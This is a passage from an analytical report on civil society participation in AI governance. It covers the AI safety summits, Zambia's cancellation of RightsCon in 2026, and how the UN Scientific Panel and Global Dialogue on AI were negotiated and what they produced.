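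At first, the results of the four summits seem to fit this argument. Bletchley produced the plan for testing models before release. At Seoul, which had an even shorter guest list, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Governments also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Paris was larger, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its declaration. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, but Hickok and colleagues point out that it has no way to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments.

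"Firmer" is relative here, because the companies' promises at Seoul were also voluntary. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that voluntary promises can even do harm by creating an illusion of progress. New Delhi did best by the number of governments that agreed to a text.

There are also only four cases, and much else changed between them. The first two summits focused on safety, and the hosts wanted commitments on it from a small number of developers. By the Paris summit, the hosts were more interested in attracting investment, and a new US administration opposed regulation. Limiting the summit to 100 guests would probably not have persuaded that administration to sign the statement.

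Paris and New Delhi are poor examples of openness. The main summit in Paris was restricted and still produced little. The crowds at New Delhi can hardly have prevented a stronger agreement, because they were outside when the leaders and chief executives met. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, only the event around the talks grew. No summit has yet included a substantial number of rights groups in the talks themselves, so there is no direct evidence that doing so would do any harm.

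A larger summit can make results harder to reach, and a negotiation among 600,000 people is impossible, but this doesn't determine whom a host should invite. Replacing five of Bletchley's 40 industry entries with rights groups or unions would have left the summit the same size. A host may also fear that companies will speak less freely, or stay away, if their critics are in the room. Bletchley gives some reason to doubt that they would stay away, as the companies came although Kak and other critics were there.

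A few critics at Bletchley may have had more effect than the many civil society sessions at New Delhi, so the groups could be making a mistake by asking for larger and more open events. Hickok and colleagues make a more promising request, for "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of holding parallel events.

### How Zambia stopped RightsCon

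In 2026 Access Now lost its own conference, and the decision came from a government and not from a company. RightsCon was due to open in the Zambian capital, Lusaka, on 5 May. Access Now expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, from over 150 countries. (In July, RightsCon (2026) gave a higher total of more than 5,000, without explaining the difference.)

The Zambian government had signed an agreement with Access Now, and on 26 April it issued a press release endorsing the conference. According to Access Now, the technology ministry telephoned the next day to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants planned to attend. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Immigration officers then began telling people arriving in the country that the conference had been cancelled.

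On the evening of 28 April, state media announced a "postponement". Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the technology minister first said some speakers still needed administrative and security clearances. The next day, Access Now received a letter requesting "comprehensive disclosure" about the topics, to ensure they fitted Zambia's "national values". Access Now says several sources informally told it that the real conditions were to moderate certain subjects and exclude some groups, including the Taiwanese, even from online sessions. It refused and advised people not to travel.

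Zambia later changed its explanation slightly. At the end of May, Thabo Kawana, a senior information ministry official, told Heard for *RightsCon* (2026) that "diplomatic sensitivities" had played a part. He called claims that outside pressure drove the decision "mischaracterisations" and said Zambia was a sovereign state.

China does not seem to have given its side in public. The Chinese embassy in Lusaka did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Human Rights Watch, and the embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to one from Reuters (Satter, 2026).

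The evidence of Chinese pressure is substantial but second-hand. Access Now relied on what a Zambian ministry told it and did not hear from Chinese diplomats itself. *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires ‘Full Alignment’ With 'National Values'* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that the Zambian news site News Diggers separately cited "well-placed sources" who said the Taiwanese delegates were the problem. Human Rights Watch heard a similar account from a member of the local organising committee but could not independently verify that China was involved. Kawana's admission about diplomacy is also consistent with Chinese pressure, though he did not name a country.

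Some observers think Chinese pressure was a convenient explanation for the Zambian government. The historian Sishuwa Sishuwa called it an "excuse" and pointed out that parliament, next door to the conference centre, was considering at least 70 bills, some of them repressive. A general election was also due in August, and the presence of thousands of human rights activists would have embarrassed the government.

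Domestic politics alone does not easily explain the timing of the cancellation, because the government had long known about the election and the conference, and it had supported another digital rights conference in Zambia in 2025. Chinese pressure over Taiwanese participants does not easily explain the timing either, since RightsCon had met in Taipei that same year and their attendance was hardly a surprise. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that already had doubts about the conference would have given in to pressure more easily. *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (Li, 2026) likewise treats them as causes that worked together.

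Nothing suggests that technology companies wanted RightsCon stopped. Some had sponsored it, and the president of the foundation behind Signal was expected to speak. Many smaller organisations could not recover the money they had spent on flights and hotels, according to Lingua Sinica's *China’s Long Arm in Lusaka*. RightsCon arranged a 24-hour online event for 22 September as a partial replacement, with a much smaller programme.

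States had kept people away from RightsCon before, without any dispute over its content. In 2023, when the conference was in Costa Rica, the authorities denied entry to more than 300 participants, mostly from the global south, who applied for visas on arrival.

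## What submissions and procedures show about the UN bodies

The UN's rules and submissions are public, which makes it easier than at the summits to compare what digital rights groups asked for with what they got. Governments kept most of the control, and companies often faced the same formal limits as the groups.

### The Advisory Body

UN Secretary-General Guterres chose the members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and companies had a prominent place on it. James Manyika of Google was one of its two co-chairs, and the other members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then of OpenAI. Digital rights groups also had a place through Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, now a member of the same UN coalition as Access Now.

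The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that work on technology and rights, commented on the body's interim report in May 2024. APC's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contains no objection to the body's membership and focuses more on how everyone else would take part. The interim report had acknowledged that many communities in the global south were largely missing from discussions of AI, and APC asked for concrete mechanisms to include them. It also asked for specific measures against the concentration of AI knowledge and power, and for a halt to risky development beyond a threshold defined in advance.

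APC saw some value in a dedicated UN organ for AI but feared more bureaucracy and a shortage of money. It thought existing bodies might be able to do the work if they coordinated better. The Advisory Body still recommended new institutions. APC's concern about money was reasonable, because the General Assembly later told the UN to support them "within existing resources".

### How governments negotiated the rules

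Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that over eight months, governments invited civil society, academics and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time, and otherwise negotiated among themselves.

The groups' own documents mention consultations on 18 February and 2 April, which fits this account. At the first, O'Brien (2025, *Oral Statement*) asked on Access Now's behalf for a panel "fully independent and free from political influence". Companies were invited to the same two consultations, so the negotiations are good evidence that governments kept outsiders at a distance, but not that they preferred companies. Large companies may also have lobbied governments privately, which a list of formal meetings would not show.

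The first draft would have divided the panel into a committee of experts and an advisory committee elected by the General Assembly. On 4 April, Access Now, ARTICLE 19, APC, the Latin American group Derechos Digitales and three other organisations objected to this "government-centric approach". In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), they warned that the elected committee could neutralise the experts' findings. They also complained that civil society had no defined role and that the draft mentioned human rights only once. They suggested holding the first Dialogue in Geneva, saying that New York would be risky for people from the Global Majority.

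Governments moved towards the groups' positions on some of these points. The final resolution created a single panel without an elected advisory committee, and the first full Dialogue took place in Geneva, though New York will host the second in May 2027. A draft that the United Nations (2025) published in June only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the August text requires them to. The groups had asked for this requirement, but other participants may have done so too, so their letter may not have caused the change. The final text still mentions human rights only once and gives civil society no defined role.

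### Which of Access Now's requests succeeded

Access Now (2025) had set out its requests in a submission on 20 February. The table compares the main ones with resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Access Now's request | What the resolution provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A public call for nominations to the Panel | An open call with published criteria | Yes |
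| Rules on conflicts of interest | Candidates must disclose conflicts, and members must keep doing so | Largely |
| An independent nomination committee | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | No |
| Equal representation of governments, companies, civil society, academia and technical experts | Balance by region and gender, but no shares for sectors | No |
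| No policy recommendations from the Panel or the Dialogue | "Non-prescriptive" reports from the Panel and a co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue | Largely |
| Hybrid meetings, with funding for participants | No rule on online access, and only voluntary donations for travel | Partly, as people could join the Geneva meeting online |
| Protection from reprisals | Nothing | No |
| A home for the Dialogue in the Internet Governance Forum | Meetings alongside other UN events | No |

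The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the UN's annual multistakeholder meeting on internet policy. Access Now wanted the Dialogue held there because governments had already recognised the forum as the main place for such discussions, and civil society had long experience participating in it. Governments instead attached the first Dialogue to AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU.

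The refusal to divide the Panel's seats equally between sectors is easier to defend. Access Now also wanted the Panel to be independent and to focus on scientific evidence, which is hard to reconcile with reserving seats for governments and companies. The resolution instead allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation, although several companies could still have two members each.

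An independent nomination committee would have been more useful, because the General Assembly's power to appoint members lets governments bargain over names. Rahimi-Midani reports that Iran wanted the selection to remain "firmly under the authority of Member States", and that other governments quietly agreed. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General must also give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

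The safeguards against corporate influence have two weaknesses. Candidates must disclose their financial interests, but the resolution does not bar candidates with such interests or require the UN to publish the disclosures. The resolution also encourages companies, among others, to help fund the Panel and the Dialogue, though these contributions must be public, so outsiders can at least check who has paid.

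### From no recommendations to red lines

In early 2026 the Dialogue's new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted outsiders more often than the negotiators had. At a consultation on 18 March, Lara Castro, speaking for Derechos Digitales, urged them to keep the process grounded in human rights law (*Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

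The groups then made detailed requests about how the meeting should run. Access Now and 31 other organisations signed Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to the co-chairs dated 16 April. On 7 May the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) repeated its main points in a formal submission. The coalition has 25 members, including Access Now, APC, ARTICLE 19, Derechos Digitales and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. It asked for:

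- at least 50% of "rotating time" for non-governmental participants, who should be able to answer governments directly;
- a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs, possibly including with their summary;
- regular reports on which contributions the organisers had used and which they had not;
- money and practical help for people who could not otherwise attend, and host countries that participants can enter without visa problems.

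The April letter called its requests "not novel demands" but commitments governments had already made. That is fair for the general principle, since the General Assembly had promised "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". But none of the passages the letter quoted promises non-governmental speakers half the speaking time. Companies are also non-governmental, so the 50% rule could have been met without giving civil society any more time.

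The coalition also wanted the Dialogue to recommend "red lines", meaning bans on uses of AI that cannot comply with human rights law. A year earlier, Access Now had wanted the Dialogue to avoid policy recommendations and focus on sharing information and building skills. The April 2025 letter also warned governments against using the Dialogue to negotiate further AI regulation.

Neither Access Now nor the coalition explained the change. The groups may have wanted a modest Dialogue in 2025 because they feared that a stronger one, controlled by governments, would displace the IGF. Once the Dialogue existed outside the IGF, they had more reason to want useful results from it. Access Now might also have written the coalition's joint position differently on its own. Even so, it had argued that the forum should make no recommendations, then joined a request for the Dialogue to recommend bans. The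 resolution provides only for a summary by the co-chairs, so the Dialogue had no obvious way to adopt such recommendations.

### What happened in Geneva

Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366 expressions of interest after the co-chairs called for people to help lead the four thematic discussions. In a letter published by the United Nations (2026), the co-chairs paired a government minister with a non-governmental figure for each theme. Rashid Khan, a co-founder of the chatbot firm Yellow.ai, was the only one of the four non-governmental leaders from a company. The others were from DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats; Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and rights groups; and Lawyers Hub Africa, whose founder, Linda Bonyo, helped lead the human rights discussion. None of the organisations behind the April letter got one of these roles,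 but it is unclear how many applied. The selection was still far more balanced than the Dublin programme, where businesses had most of the speaking slots.

More than 4,200 people from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 countries registered for the meeting on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing sessions. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 1,000 organisations outside government, perhaps because not everyone who registered came. Neither set of totals separates companies from civil society, so they don't show which had the larger presence.

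*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent more of the written submissions than any other group, and that over half of them came from Asia and Africa. This differs from the summits, though the number of submissions is weak evidence of their influence.

Access Now spoke in the human rights discussion on the second day. In *Oral Statement*, Giandana Gigena (2026) asked for binding rules on surveillance technology and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of the laws of war. Access Now also called for Global Majority countries to have the means to build their own technical capacity, because people need "agency", not only access. The statement contained no complaint about how the UN ran the meeting. Access Now was unlikely to win the halt there, because resolution 79/325 limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

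APC had a more prominent slot, a keynote in the closing plenary with senior government representatives. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima (2026) admitted to feeling "a bit uneasy" and said that governments were still struggling to govern the internet well and were now under great pressure to design new arrangements for AI. APC wanted them to learn from existing forums, including the IGF, instead of acting as though they were starting from scratch.

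The four speakers on the closing panel of the same session were a UN official, a Namibian minister, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. No company executive was on the panel. Marcus said it was good that every UN member state now had a seat, but that inclusion "cannot stop at the level of states". She proposed a separate track for citizens from affected communities, and wanted their contributions to lead to results that somebody was accountable for.

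### What the groups made of it

On 31 July, five civil society coalitions, including the one to which Access Now belongs, published a joint assessment. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue "an important start", but said governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage directly. This suggests that the request for real-time exchange had only limited success. The report also considered women and Indigenous peoples underrepresented.

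Some of the coalitions' recommendations were practical: help with visas, especially for people from the global south, and a way for those who could not attend or get the floor to contribute. They also asked the UN to confirm speakers explicitly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks in advance, presumably because some people had learned of changes too late. As with the summit statements, there are no figures for how many people had these problems.

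WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document abuses, contributed to the assessment and wants affected people to participate "not only in the room, but in shaping the decisions". However, the Dialogue offered few decisions to shape. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the United States either stayed out of the Dialogue or took only a marginal part. A larger role in Geneva would therefore have given civil society little power over the biggest AI companies.

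The coalitions wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on unacceptable uses, such as biometric mass surveillance and some kinds of social scoring. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of agreement the co-chairs identified. The list includes human rights and the protection of children but does not mention bans.

Governments themselves disagreed, so the co-chairs did not necessarily ignore the groups. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The groups often speak of the Global Majority's interests and human rights together, but many Global Majority governments put access to technology first.

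Some organisations in the global south also objected to more than the procedure. Three days before the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* said that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and gives powerful corporations impunity. The two coalitions wanted an end to the extraction of labour and resources from poorer countries, and investment in public computing power, neither of which more speaking time at the UN would provide.

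The September 2026 debate about slowing down frontier AI raised another worry, that governments would act quickly and consult only the companies. On 2 October the MAP-AI project, which the Global Network Initiative runs with a research centre at National Law University Delhi, published an open letter with 80 endorsers. The endorsers wanted outsiders to be deeply involved in writing AI laws, to prevent the industry from gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it (regulatory capture) and to guard against "inappropriate government action".

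The endorsers also preferred several coordinated initiatives to a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. They wanted the UN to build agreement on a basic set of issues, and the AI summits to raise money and hold governments and companies to their promises. This position is much more cautious than the global moratorium that another civil society coalition had demanded three days earlier. The Global Network Initiative's corporate members may have encouraged moderation, but the letter also criticises AI firms and asks them to do more to respect human rights.

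### The case for state-led talks

Governments have a good claim to lead these talks because they have to carry out whatever they agree to, and in democracies voters can remove them. NGOs are not elected, and a group that can afford to send someone to Geneva may not speak for people who cannot afford to go.

The UN's particular strength is bringing all countries together on formally equal terms. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the Dialogue's legitimacy to this universality, while accepting that it makes agreement harder. At the opening, Guterres said the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table" (ITU, 2026). That matters to small states, few of which had a place at Bletchley or Seoul. One co-chair recalled a small country's representative telling the meeting, "We are here not to be a footnote."

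In the April 2026 letter, the groups answered that participation is a human right and also makes decisions more accountable and legitimate. They noted that governments had repeatedly agreed to involve everyone concerned. Many UN members are not democracies, so the argument about voters does not apply to them, and even elected governments may neglect the people their AI systems harm.

These replies justify a right to be heard, but not a particular division of speaking time. With more than 160 delegations at a two-day meeting, reserving half of every session for non-government speakers would leave many small states with almost no speaking time. The 50% rule makes more sense for the thematic discussions, which are meant for debate, than for the plenary, where governments give formal statements.

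The organisers could publish reports on how they used each contribution without raising this conflict, because governments would still make the decisions. These reports would be most useful before the second Dialogue, when the new co-chairs must hold intergovernmental consultations on priorities for AI governance. The results will inform a UN review at which the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution requires the co-chairs to take account of contributions from others but does not give those contributors a place in the consultations.
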